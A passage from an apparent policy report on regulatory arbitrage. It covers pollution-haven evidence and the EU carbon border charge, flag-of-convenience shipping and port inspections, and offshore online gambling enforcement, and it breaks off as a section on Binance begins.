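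With this correction, a 1% rise in an industry's pollution-control costs increased net imports by about 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada. Over the period, the average industry's pollution-control costs rose by 0.64 percentage points as a share of value added. Levinson and Taylor estimate that this increased annual net imports by $14 million from Mexico and $79 million from Canada. The total of $93 million is about 0.6% of the $15.6 billion of goods the industry shipped each year.

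The same $93 million looks larger when compared with the growth in trade. Levinson and Taylor estimate that pollution costs account for roughly a tenth of the total increase in trade with the two countries. Both descriptions are accurate, so people arguing about environmental rules can cite whichever supports their position.

The estimate is uncertain. It falls to $59 million without the geographical correction, and the correction fails one standard statistical test, which suggests that some of the state characteristics may have influenced trade in other ways. Costs also rose much more than average in a few industries. For the 20 industries with the largest increases, the uncorrected method implies an extra $37 million a year in net imports from Mexico and $302 million from Canada, but Levinson and Taylor warn that an estimate for average industries may not be accurate for extreme ones.

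Canada gained more business in dollars than Mexico, largely because it already traded far more with the United States. Even so, this fits poorly with the pollution haven hypothesis, since Canada is a rich country and not an obvious place for companies to avoid environmental law.

### Which industries move

An average can hide strong responses in a few industries. Ederington, Levinson and Minier, in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, looked for such responses in data on 382 American industries from 1978 to 1992. Across all of them, a 20% increase in an industry's environmental costs was associated with an increase of less than 1% in net imports, which was not statistically significant.

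They then separated trade with members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from trade with everyone else. Higher environmental costs had no clear effect on trade with OECD members but a significant effect on trade with other countries, proportionally about five times the overall average. This appears to conflict with Levinson and Taylor's result for Canada, which belongs to the OECD. The two teams used different periods, groups of countries and methods, so the disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong, but it leaves doubt about where the business goes.

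Their other test compared industries by how easily they can move. They measured the cost of shipping an industry's products (high for cement), the value of its buildings relative to its sales (high for pulp mills), and how much its firms cluster together (as carpet makers do). In the more mobile industries, a rise of one percentage point in environmental costs as a share of materials increased net imports by 1.5% of shipments, compared with 0.2% in the less mobile ones. (The paper's text calls these changes decreases, but its regression table shows increases.) The cost of buildings explained most of the difference between the two groups.

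Ederington and colleagues also tested the idea that pollution control is too cheap to matter. If that were right, a given increase in its cost should have more effect in heavily polluting industries, where it is a larger part of the budget. It seemed to have less effect there, but the difference mostly disappeared when they allowed for how hard plants are to move, because the dirtiest industries also tend to have the least mobile plants.

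The OECD's *Global value chains, environmental policies, and the Pollution Haven hypothesis* summarises a study of 29 countries between 1990 and 2009. Differences in environmental policy had no detectable effect on total manufacturing exports. But a country somewhat stricter than its trading partner (at the 75th percentile of gaps between countries) exported 4% less in dirty industries than it would have if the two had been equally strict (the median gap).

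Karlsson (2025), in *Do stringent environmental regulations really hurt competitiveness?*, re-examined this result with a stricter statistical model. He compared foreign and domestic sales for 31 countries between 1990 and 2006, and controlled for anything that affected a particular exporter, importer or pair of countries. When a country's rules became 10% stricter relative to a trading partner's, its polluting industries' exports to that partner fell by 1.1%. His model estimated a 7.5% effect for the same change in strictness that the OECD had estimated at 4%.

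Karlsson's estimated effect disappeared when he added domestic sales to the data, and returned when he also allowed for the general growth of world trade. There are good reasons for both changes, but the result deserves some caution because it is sensitive to them, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

When he analyzed nine polluting industries separately, the effect was clear in only three: iron and steel, industrial chemicals and other chemicals. He reports that earlier researchers had classed all three as mobile, which fits the American finding. He also suggests that pollution havens may have become more common since 1990 because trade became much easier. If so, people who warned about them in the 1970s were right, but thirty or forty years early.

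### Moving to the next county or abroad

The Clean Air Act offers something closer to an experiment. Since the 1970s the EPA has compared the air in each American county with national limits. If a county exceeds the limit for a pollutant, the state must impose tough rules on plants there that emit it. Plants in cleaner counties face much lighter rules, even if they make the same product for the same customers.

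Michael Greenstone compared polluting plants with other plants in strictly and less strictly regulated counties, as counties moved between the two groups. Between 1972 and 1987, the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others, or about 39,000 a year. They also lost $37 billion of capital and $75 billion of output in those industries, in 1987 dollars, by the same comparison.

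Greenstone's figure is a relative loss, so it isn't a count of jobs that left the United States. Suppose two counties have 1,000 factory jobs each, and a strict rule in one moves 100 of them to the other. The counties now have 900 and 1,100, a gap of 200, although the country has lost no jobs. The figure is still good evidence that rules affect where factories grow. Cherniwchan, Copeland and Taylor (2013), in *Environmental Regulations and International Competitiveness*, judged effects of this kind large and replicable. They added that these rules required firms to install particular equipment, and that a pollution tax might have cost firms less.

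Moving to another county is usually easier than moving abroad, and Dechezleprêtre and Sato find that environmental rules are more likely to shift jobs within a country than across its borders.

Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, used the same county rules to measure how much production moved abroad. Firms with many plants in polluted counties faced more regulation than competitors in the same industry whose plants were in clean ones. Hanna tested whether the more regulated firms also expanded more overseas, using confidential government data on American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. Regulated firms increased their foreign assets in polluting industries by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%.

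This came to only about 0.6% of the multinationals' domestic assets in those industries. Hanna regards her estimate as a lower bound, because some firms would have moved to a clean American county instead, whereas a uniform national rule might have driven them overseas. Heavily regulated firms didn't favour developing countries over rich ones, contrary to what the pollution haven hypothesis would predict.

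### Batteries sent to Mexico

The economists Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found a case where relocation was large and harmful. Recyclers melt down old car batteries to recover the lead, and some of it escapes into the air. In 2009 a new American standard cut the permitted concentration of lead in the air to a tenth of the old limit. Mexico's rules were much looser.

Airborne lead fell sharply near the American plants, most of which recycled batteries. Exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly, and Mexican recyclers increased their output relative to similar industries. Tanaka and colleagues then compared babies born within two miles of the Mexican plants with babies born slightly farther away, and found that birth outcomes got worse near the plants. This is better evidence than a comparison of whole cities, because families in the two areas were probably similar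 apart from their exposure to lead.

This is a pollution haven effect between a rich country and a poorer one, with measurements of both the trade and the damage. The effect would barely show up in a study that averaged across hundreds of industries. The American standard may still have been worthwhile, but an assessment that counted only health effects in the United States would have overstated its benefit.

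### Whether freer trade is to blame

A direct test of the pollution haven hypothesis requires a change in trade barriers as well as a difference in rules, and few researchers have done one. Ederington, Levinson and Minier examined why American manufacturing had shifted towards cleaner industries while tariffs were falling. They found that American imports had also shifted towards cleaner industries, whereas imports should have become dirtier if the country had been sending its dirty industries abroad. They also found that tariff changes hadn't affected polluting industries more than others.

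Cherniwchan and colleagues describe early results in which NAFTA's tariff cuts led American plants to emit less soot, lead and toxic chemicals. The plants seemed to have become cleaner, and there was no sign that they had moved their polluting work to Mexico.

Firms also differ in how much they gain from weak rules. In China in the mid-1990s, polluting joint ventures funded from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan tended to choose provinces that charged little for water pollution, while those funded from elsewhere did not. Multinationals from countries with strict rules often bring the cleaner technology they already use at home, so they benefit less from being allowed to pollute.

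### Whether regulation can pay for itself

Michael Porter's claim that strict rules can make firms more competitive is called the Porter hypothesis. An obvious objection is that a profitable firm shouldn't need a law to make it look for savings. Dechezleprêtre and Sato mention several answers. Managers may avoid changes that would benefit the owners but make their own jobs harder. Firms may also put less effort into finding savings because competitors can copy what they discover.

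As an example of the second, suppose a cleaner process costs $10 million to develop and would save each of five firms $3 million. No firm will develop it alone, because it would spend $10 million to save $3 million. If a new rule leads the five to develop it together, each pays $2 million and comes out $1 million ahead.

Environmental rules lead firms to develop cleaner technology and do less research on polluting technology. But in their updated 2017 review, Dechezleprêtre and Sato still found that the gains didn't cover the regulated firms' costs.

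Other firms may gain even if the regulated ones lose. Dechezleprêtre and Sato report that low-carbon inventions give other inventors more usable knowledge than the dirty technologies they replace. The OECD study found that countries with stricter rules earned more from exports in clean industries and less in dirty ones. This could be good for a country, but steel mill owners will still ask for protection from foreign rivals.

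### Charging for carbon at the border

Relocation is especially damaging to climate policy. If a factory moves its soot abroad, the people near the old site breathe cleaner air. But a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted, so a rule that only moves emissions abroad does not reduce warming. Economists call this movement of emissions carbon leakage.

The European Union gave factories free emission permits to discourage them from moving to countries with weaker rules, but the permits also weakened their reason to cut emissions. The EU is now replacing them with the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which charges importers roughly what a European producer would have paid for the same emissions. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity.

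For each tonne of a product, let E be the emissions from making it, B the emissions benchmark for that product, F the share of the benchmark that European producers still receive as free permits, P the EU permit price, and A any carbon price already paid abroad. The importer owes

(E − F × B) × P − A,

or nothing if this is negative. The free permits come off because otherwise a European mill would pay for only part of its emissions while a foreign one paid for all of them.

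The table applies this to two foreign steel mills that have paid no carbon price at home. The permit price of €80 and the benchmark of 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel are illustrative. The shares of free permits come from the timetable the EU adopted in 2023.

| Year | Free permits (F) | Charge if the mill emits 2 tonnes | Charge if the mill emits 1.4 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | €51 | €3 |
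| 2030 | 51.5% | €102 | €54 |
| 2034 | 0% | €160 | €112 |

The dirtier mill pays €48 more than the cleaner mill every year, so it has a reason to become cleaner from the start. The cleaner mill pays almost nothing in 2026. If the exporting country introduced its own carbon price of €10 a tonne, the dirtier mill would pay €20 at home and €20 less at the European border. The exporting country's government would keep money that would otherwise go to the EU, which gives it a much stronger incentive to regulate than being urged to do so.

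To know E, officials need figures from the foreign factory. Importers can use the factory's own data if an accredited inspector has verified it. Otherwise they must use default values, which the Commission has set high so that clean producers will want to supply real figures. The EU exempts anyone who imports less than 50 tonnes of most covered goods a year. The Commission expected this to spare about 90% of importers the paperwork while covering about 99% of the emissions.

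The charge applies to goods imported since 1 January 2026. For a little over two years before that, importers only had to report emissions. They can't buy the certificates they need until February 2027, and their first annual declarations are due that September, so it is too early to measure how much the charge has reduced leakage.

Foreign governments began responding to the border charge before anyone had to pay it. China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in March 2025, and Turkey passed a climate law that July to set up a carbon market. Both countries sell these goods to Europe. But China had been planning the extension for years, so the charge can be only part of the reason for it. Britain decided to introduce a similar charge in January 2027.

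Companies can get around the charge in several ways. A company with one clean mill and one dirty one can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without reducing its emissions. A manufacturer can also turn dirty steel into a product that the charge doesn't cover, such as a washing machine, before shipping it to Europe. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the charge to about 180 products made largely of steel or aluminium. European exporters also remain at a disadvantage abroad, because they pay for carbon at home and compete with firms that don't.

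### Objections and trade law

India objects that the charge makes poorer countries pay at a rate set for rich ones, though rich countries caused most past emissions and promised under the climate treaties to do more. The complaint is fair, and returning the revenue to poorer exporting countries would answer part of it. Russia started a case against the charge at the WTO in May 2025. The United States put pressure on the EU instead, and in a joint statement that August the EU agreed to work on more flexibility in how it applies the charge.

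Rules about a product itself fit within WTO law more easily than rules about how it was made. A government must generally treat imported goods no worse than "like" domestic ones. A car that fails an exhaust test differs from one that passes, but two steel beams of the same grade are probably like products even if one came from a much dirtier mill. An exporter can therefore argue that charging €51 on one beam and €3 on the other is discrimination.

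The EU can first answer that its own mills pay on the same basis. If that fails, it can invoke trade law's exceptions for measures that protect health or conserve natural resources, but it would have to show that the charge doesn't discriminate arbitrarily between countries. The United States lost its case over shrimp and sea turtles on this point in 1998. It then changed how it applied the rule, letting other countries use different methods if they protected turtles about as well, and won when Malaysia challenged it again in 2001.

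That precedent helps the EU, because the EU looks at the factory's emissions and doesn't require foreign governments to copy European law. The EU's case is weaker on the deduction for carbon prices, because mills get no deduction if their government cuts emissions by ordering them to install better furnaces instead of charging for carbon. The EU can reply that these mills will owe less because their emissions will be lower, but they will still have paid for the furnaces.

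The WTO may never issue a final ruling, because the losing government can appeal to its Appellate Body, which has not had enough members to hear cases since December 2019. For now, the threat of retaliation by large trading partners probably matters more to the EU than the risk of losing a case.

### When relocation is large

A firm will move to a country with weaker rules if the savings exceed the cost of moving. Let c be the compliance cost it avoids per tonne, t the extra transport cost per tonne, q its annual output in tonnes, and T the number of years it expects the difference in rules to last. By moving, the firm saves (c − t) × q × T but has to spend M on a new plant. The next table gives made-up figures for three plants, with T set to 10 years, no interest, and all other costs the same in both places.

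| Plant | Cost avoided per tonne (c) | Extra transport per tonne (t) | Tonnes a year (q) | Gain over 10 years | Cost of new plant (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cement works | $5 | $20 | 1 million | None | $200 million |
| Steel mill | $30 | $15 | 1 million | $150 million | $1 billion |
| Battery recycler | $100 | $20 | 100,000 | $80 million | $10 million |

The cement works stays because it would lose money on every tonne it shipped back. The battery recycler moves because its compliance cost is high, its transport is cheap, and it can expand an existing smelter in the other country. It would recover the cost of moving in 15 months, so even a short-lived difference in rules would justify the move.

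The steel mill stays for now. When its furnaces wear out, the owner will have to pay for new ones wherever they are, so only the difference in building costs will count against moving. A saving of $150 million could then be enough to justify the move. This kind of relocation can take decades, and it happens when the company builds a replacement elsewhere, without a dramatic closure. Researchers who follow an industry for ten or fifteen years may miss much of it.

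## Shipping: changing a ship's flag and inspecting it in port

A shipowner can move to weaker rules by filling in forms, whereas a steelmaker would have to pay for a new mill. The law that applies on board can change from Denmark's to the Comoros's while the ship, its crew and its route stay the same. If cheap relocation were enough to cause a race to the bottom, shipping should have had one.

### What a flag state does

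The country that registers a merchant ship is its flag state. The flag state's law governs the ship on the high seas, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the flag state responsible for enforcing international rules on board. Governments agree on those rules at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency. The rules include standards for construction, fire safety, lifeboats, crew training and pollution.

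A ship's flag state has to survey it, issue its certificates and act if the owner breaks the rules. IMO can't detain a ship. Most flag states delegate the surveys to classification societies, private bodies that charge the owner for the work. The owner therefore has a good deal of choice over both the state that regulates the ship and the society that surveys it.

The Convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but doesn't define the term, so a country can run an open registry, which accepts ships whose owners live elsewhere. RUSI's *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform* reports that American-owned ships registered in Panama in the 1920s could keep serving alcohol during Prohibition. Owners now mainly want low taxes, quick service and freedom to hire foreign crews, and the registries want the fees.

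The open registries of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands hold around 45% of the world's carrying capacity, according to the Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *Liberia strengthens top flag position while Singapore leapfrogs Hong Kong*. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* puts the share of the ten largest open registries at 55%, and Liberia's alone at 18.1%. Few owners of Liberian-flagged ships are Liberian. Greek companies controlled 5,124 ships in January 2025, and the Greek newspaper To Vima reports that only 562 of them flew the Greek flag. A costly new safety rule for Greek-flagged ships would therefore not apply to most of the Greek fleet, and owners could easily reflag the rest.

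### Inspecting foreign ships

The control point for shipping is the port, where officials board foreign merchant ships and can detain any that are unsafe. This system is called port state control, and warships are exempt from it. Officials apply the main IMO rules even to ships from countries that never signed the treaties, so an owner gains nothing in these ports by registering a ship in one of those countries.

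A strict port could lose traffic to a lenient one along the coast, so neighbouring countries have a reason to coordinate their inspections. Fourteen European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (MoU) in 1982, four years after the tanker Amoco Cadiz spilled its cargo off Brittany. The Paris MoU now has 28 members, all European except Canada. The other members suspended Russia in May 2022. Similar groups cover most other coasts, and the US Coast Guard runs its own inspection programme.

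Before a ship reaches a port such as Rotterdam, the Paris MoU's database has given it a risk profile based on its type, age, flag, classification society, operating company and past inspections. High-risk ships are due for inspection every five or six months and low-risk ones only every two or three years, so a well-rated flag saves a ship's owners time.

The inspector checks the certificates and looks around the ship, then examines it more closely if something seems wrong. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 16,474 inspections in 2025, of which 60% found at least one deficiency. Fire safety accounted for about a sixth of the deficiencies. Most deficiencies don't stop a ship from sailing, but inspectors detain it if they find a clear danger to the crew, the ship or the sea. They did this 688 times, in 4.18% of inspections. That rate was well above the 2.99% of 2019 but only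 slightly above the nearly 3.9% of 2016 and 2017.

A detained ship stays in port until its defects are fixed, or sails to an agreed repair yard if they can't be fixed there. Members can ban a ship from every port in the group for repeated detentions, leaving without permission or not going to the repair yard. A first ban lasts at least three months and a second at least a year. The members banned 19 ships in 2025. Over three years they banned 45, including 33 for repeated detentions and 11 for not going to the repair yard.

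The Paris MoU publishes the result of every inspection, and each year it puts flags on a white, grey or black list. It starts from an acceptable detention rate, p, of 7%. If a flag's ships had N inspections over three years, the limits are

Np ± (0.5 + 1.645√(Np(1 − p))).

A flag is white if its detentions are within the lower limit, black if they exceed the upper limit, and grey if they fall in between. The limits allow for chance. A flag with 100 inspections is white if it has two detentions or fewer and black if it has twelve or more. According to Hansa's *Paris MoU sees an increase in the number of ships detained*, the lists in force since July 2026 have 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black, and they are used in each ship's risk profile.

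### Whether inspections prevent accidents

Ships seem to be in better condition after an inspection. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) uses 4,080 Swedish records from 1996 to 2001. In 874 repeated inspections, inspectors reported 63% fewer deficiencies than they had the previous time.

Some of that fall might have happened anyway. If inspectors pick ships that look unusually bad, many will look closer to normal on the next visit. Ships whose owners avoid Sweden after a bad inspection also drop out of the data, and these may be the worst ones. Still, owners must have repaired some of what the inspectors listed.

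Accidents matter more than deficiencies, but there is less evidence on them. *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections* (2007) combined 183,819 inspections from several regions with six years of accident records. It could measure an effect of inspections on the probability of very serious casualties, the category that includes lost ships and deaths, but not on the probability of less serious ones. The effect is hard to isolate because inspectors choose risky ships, which would have more accidents than others even without inspections.

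The deficiencies that inspectors record appear to be relevant to safety. *Exploring Key Factors for Long-Term Vessel Incident Risk Prediction* (2024) found that past deficiencies help predict which ships will have incidents later. This supports using deficiencies to choose which ships to inspect, but it doesn't show that inspections prevent incidents.

Claims that port inspections reduce accidents need more caution. Mejia, Cariou and Wolff (2010), in *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections*, say port control played a major role in reducing accidents, but their data, from 42,000 inspections around the Indian Ocean, cover deficiencies rather than accidents. The Asia-Pacific group, the Tokyo MoU, points to a strong correlation between its casualty and detention rates, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. But both rates can fall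 because newer ships replace old ones. Inspections probably prevent some of the worst accidents, though nobody has a firm estimate of how many.

### Whether registries raced to the bottom

Open registries seem to meet both of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions for a regulatory race, since owners can change flag cheaply and the registries depend on owners' fees. Yet the three largest open registries are all on the Paris white list.

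| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | Grey |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

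A big registry can be on the white list with an above-average detention rate. The average over these years was about 4%, and Panama's rate was well above that and Liberia's slightly above. South Korea had a lower rate than either but is on the grey list, because the formula allows a wide margin for chance in small samples. Flags also have different mixes of ships. In 2025 inspectors detained 6.8% of general cargo ships but only 2% of container ships, so a registry can have a low detention rate partly because of the types of ship it registers.

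Even so, Liberia and the Marshall Islands are much closer to Greece, at 2.8%, than to the Comoros, probably because port inspections made bad ships expensive. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a detention costs an owner $100,000 in lost earnings. A neglected ship under a poor flag has two inspections a year and a 20% chance of detention each time, so detentions cost its owner an average of $40,000 a year. A well-kept ship under a good flag has one inspection every two years and a 2% chance of detention, for an average of $1,000 a year. Neglecting the ship and using the poor flag pays only if it saves more than $39,000 a year.

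The $39,000 doesn't apply to a ship that never visits the inspecting ports, so any saving is worth having. This seems to have split the market. Registries that want large international fleets have to keep their ships acceptable to strict ports, while a few small ones serve owners who care less about that. So there was no general race to the bottom in the safety rules that inspectors enforce. It is harder to say whether there was a race to the top, because one set of figures can't show how the large registries have changed. Port inspections also don't stop registries from competing on tax.

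Refusing landing rights to unsafe airlines has the same limitation, but ships can avoid strict countries more easily. A tanker can usually sail past a country's coast without the permission an airliner needs to cross its airspace.

### Tankers that avoid strict ports

The shadow fleet consists of tankers, most of them old, that carry oil from Russia, Iran and other countries under Western sanctions. Owners who evade sanctions also tend to leave reputable registries, insurers and classification societies. The Paris MoU warns in its annual report that such ships may be substandard and pass through its members' waters without calling at a port, so its inspection system doesn't cover them.

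Large open registries have become less willing to take these tankers. Lloyd's List reports that a campaign group found no ships in Liberia's fleet suspected of carrying Iranian oil, and that Panama has been removing shadow-fleet ships from its own. Many owners have turned to fraud instead. They falsely claim a real flag, or buy papers from a fake registry that uses the name of a country that may not register foreign-going ships.

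The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026) reports that IMO now lists 580 falsely flagged ships, up from 470 at the end of 2025. The article relies on the maritime data firm Windward, which tracked 275 tankers using fraudulent registries in the second quarter of 2026, about 90% of them under Western sanctions. Windward sells software for finding these ships, so it benefits from alarm about them, but IMO's list also shows an increase.

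The IMO approved voluntary guidelines for ship registries in spring 2026. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* (2026) points out that no binding international framework governs how countries register ships. Paris MoU members are drawing up common guidance on suspicious certificates, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026). The guidance will help only when a ship comes into port.

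Navies can intercept some of the other ships at sea. A ship with a false flag may legally have no nationality, which gives other countries grounds to board it. *Western Seizures Drive Sanctioned Tankers Back to Russian Registry* (Schuler, 2026) reported nine interdictions of stateless tankers in just over eight weeks. At the time, Windward expected at least 120 tankers to move to Russia's flag in the following months. By the middle of the year, it had tracked about 60 doing so.

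*Under the Russian Flag* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, explains that a genuine Russian flag removes the legal ground that every successful European boarding so far has relied on. The flag also makes Russia answerable for the ship, which Moscow had been trying to avoid. That responsibility could matter after an oil spill, but it doesn't bring the tanker into a port with strict inspections beforehand. Ports in India and China could inspect these ships when they deliver their oil, though governments that want the cargo have less reason to delay it.

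### Ships re-registered before scrapping

Owners of ships bound for the scrapyard also have little reason to worry about European inspectors. Since the end of 2018, the EU has required owners of large EU-flagged ships to scrap them only at yards on an approved list. Ships contain asbestos, oil and heavy metals, and many South Asian yards break them up on open beaches. Eleven workers died in South Asian yards in 2025, according to *Platform publishes list of ships dismantled worldwide in 2025* (2026) by the NGO Shipbreaking Platform, which campaigns against beach scrapping.

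In 2023 South Asian yards, which break ships on beaches, offered over €500 per tonne of a ship's empty weight for bulk carriers and tankers, compared with €280–340 in Turkey and €84–102 in the EU. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1257/2013* (2025) estimates that the gap between South Asia and Europe can exceed €1.5 million for an average ship. Owners usually sell to a "cash buyer", a dealer who often registers the ship under a new flag for its last voyage and delivers it to the yard. Between 2013 and 2023, 324 ships left an EU flag less than a year before recycling, often for Palau, St Kitts and Nevis or the Comoros.

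Nearly every ship that still had an EU flag when it was scrapped went to an approved yard, as the EU rule requires. The Commission thinks it fairer to count every ship that had an EU flag a year before it was scrapped. On that measure, 135 ships went to approved yards between 2019 and 2023 and 108 did not. The approved share rose from 33% in 2019 to 86% in 2023, but the 2023 figure covers only 29 ships, and few ships were scrapped worldwide that year.

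The approved list has had more success with the yards. Of Turkey's 22 yards, 18 applied to join, and fatal accidents in Turkish yards fell from an average of 7.1 a year in 2010–2018 to 1.7 in 2020–2023. Less scrapping may explain part of the fall. No yard in Bangladesh or Pakistan had applied by the end of 2023, and they had little need to because so many ships arrived under other flags.

Owners were still changing flags in 2025. The gas carrier Seapeak Asia switched its flag from Spain to the Bahamas in September and to St Kitts and Nevis in December, and was then beached in Bangladesh. The Shipbreaking Platform says the changes appear designed to avoid the EU rule, and cites local reports that two workers died while beaching the ship.

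The Commission had foreseen this and in 2012 proposed penalties for the previous owner if a ship left its EU flag and went to an unapproved yard within six months of the sale. Some member states objected, and lawmakers dropped the idea. An owner could have avoided the penalty by selling earlier, but a dealer would then have had to hold an old ship for six months, idle or in service, which would have used up some of the €1.5 million. The penalty would also have fallen on a company that probably had other ships and an office in Europe, rather than on a ship that would not return.

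## Online gambling and crypto: supplying customers from abroad

An online casino's customers need an internet connection and a way to pay, and the company can keep its staff, computers and licence in another country. The owner can therefore choose which government regulates the business, much as a shipowner chooses a flag. But a tanker has to unload its oil somewhere, even if it avoids strict ports, and officials can inspect it there. The casino customer's government has no similar opportunity for inspection.

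That government can still act on services the business needs, such as banks, internet providers and app stores. It can also arrest the people who run the business if they travel. Gambling companies began finding ways round these controls in the 1990s, and cryptocurrency exchanges later used many of the same methods.

### Gambling licences from small islands

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with about 100,000 people, began licensing internet gambling in the mid-1990s as a source of income besides tourism. By the government's account, the industry peaked in 1999 with up to 119 licensed operators and around 3,000 employees. By 2003, 28 operators and fewer than 500 jobs remained, and the government blamed American efforts to keep the operators out of the US market.

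Curaçao, a Caribbean island in the Kingdom of the Netherlands, made licences easier to get. For more than twenty years, its government licensed a few private companies, which sold sublicences to gambling sites. They earned more by selling more sublicences, so they had little reason to reject bad sites. The private societies that survey ships have a similar incentive because shipowners pay them, but port inspectors can check the ships afterwards.

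The Netherlands eventually pressed for reform by attaching conditions to the money it lent Curaçao during the Covid pandemic. Under a law in force since December 2024, a public regulator licenses each operator directly. Most of the governments whose citizens used Curaçao's casinos had no such leverage over the island.

### Antigua's case against the United States

American prosecutors relied on a 1961 law against taking sports bets by wire. In 2000 a New York jury convicted Jay Cohen, an American who had run a betting site from Antigua. He had returned to the United States to contest the charge, while his partners stayed in Antigua. The judge sentenced him to 21 months in prison.

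Antigua complained to the WTO in March 2003. Under the WTO's agreement on services, each member lists the kinds of service it will open to foreign suppliers. The United States had listed "other recreational services" in 1994 but argued that it had never meant to include gambling. The WTO's judges ruled that this category covered gambling, so banning foreign sites broke the US commitment.

The United States then invoked an exception for measures necessary to protect public morals. The first panel rejected this because the United States had refused to discuss alternatives with Antigua. The Appellate Body reversed that finding in April 2005, according to a summary on the campaign site Our World Is Not for Sale. But the United States still lost on a narrower point because, as with the shrimp ban, it had pursued a legitimate aim unevenly. Its law appeared to let American firms, but not foreign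 ones, take online bets on horse races.

Antigua's ambassador later described the ruling less carefully, telling the WTO that the Appellate Body had found the United States could not use a morals defence (Intellectual Property Watch, 2017). He had a stronger case when he complained that American gambling companies continued to thrive while foreign ones stayed shut out.

The United States responded by withdrawing gambling from its commitments and offering larger trading partners better access to other services. In December 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, compared with the $3.4 billion it had requested. Tariffs on American goods would mainly have raised prices for Antiguans, so the arbitrators let Antigua suspend protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property instead.

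Antigua still had no settlement in 2017, 14 years after it complained, and *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, the US Trade Representative's page on the case, lists it as pending. Trade law gave a small supplier country a right, but it could not impose losses large enough to make the large country respond. Conditional market access works in the opposite direction, because suppliers have much to lose if they are shut out of a large market.

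### Blocking the payments

In 2006 Congress attached the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act to a law on port security. The Act made it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept payment for an illegal online bet, but it didn't punish players. It also led regulators to require banks and card networks to have procedures for blocking such payments. Card networks already gave each merchant a code for its type of business, so a bank could refuse any payment coded as gambling, which was much easier than finding millions of players.

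Publicly traded companies left the American market quickly. PartyGaming, a poker company listed in London, earned about three quarters of its revenue from Americans. Its shares fell by more than half in a day after Congress passed the bill, and it stopped serving American customers. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, which were privately owned, stayed and picked up many of those customers. The law shifted business from the firms with the most to lose by breaking it to firms that were willing to take the risk.

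In April 2011, four and a half years after the law passed, prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against 11 people, including the founders of PokerStars, Full Tilt and Absolute Poker. According to the indictment, the sites had disguised players' deposits as payments to online shops for goods such as golf balls and jewellery. When banks discovered this, the sites' agents found small, struggling banks that would process the money in return for fees or investment. The government seized the sites' internet addresses, and PokerStars and Full Tilt stopped taking American bets within days.

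PokerStars settled in 2012 for $731 million without admitting wrongdoing. Part of the money went to repay customers of Full Tilt. Prosecutors said Full Tilt had owed its players about $390 million when it had only about $60 million in the bank. Full Tilt held a licence from Alderney, one of the Channel Islands. The Alderney regulator suspended the licence more than two months after the indictment, too late to help customers who had taken the licence as a sign that their money was safe.

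### How much gambling stays on licensed sites

Some governments now license online casinos and try to draw players away from foreign ones. They estimate the share of gambling that takes place on licensed sites, which the industry calls channelisation. Sweden's regulator estimated it at about 85% in 2024, below the government's goal of 90%.

The Dutch regulator's figures for the same period differ depending on whether one counts gamblers or money. About nine in ten Dutch online gamblers used only licensed sites, but those sites took only about half of the money. On those figures, the remaining tenth lost roughly nine times as much per person to unlicensed sites as the others lost to licensed ones. Licensed Dutch sites must check whether a customer can afford to deposit more than €700 a month. The heavy gamblers this rule is meant for have the most reason to use a site that doesn't apply it.

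These estimates are rough because unlicensed casinos don't report their income, so regulators have to infer it from web traffic and surveys. Licensed companies also tend to quote high figures for the illegal market when they argue against new taxes and limits. But the problem seems real, because each restriction that protects customers on licensed sites also gives some of them a reason to move to unlicensed ones.

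Governments can also order internet providers to block foreign sites. Australia has done this since 2019 and has blocked more than a thousand gambling and affiliate sites. Its regulator says over 220 illegal services have left the market since it began enforcing tougher rules in 2017. But a blocked casino can reopen under a new web address the same day, so these counts are a better measure of the regulator's activity than of how much people gamble on such sites.

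The most careful evaluation of website blocking, by the economists Brett Danaher, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang, deals with pirated films in Britain. It compared heavy users of the blocked sites with lighter users. When internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay, a dominant site, in 2012, users mostly moved to other pirate sites. When providers blocked 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014, affected users turned more to paid, legal services. Blocking probably works only if it covers most of the alternatives at once and people have something legal to switch to. Gamblers turned away by licensed sites have no legal substitute, so the result may not apply to the people whom gambling rules most need to protect.

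### Binance's search for a home

Online casinos had a licence from some jurisdiction, but Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, denied for years that it even had a headquarters.

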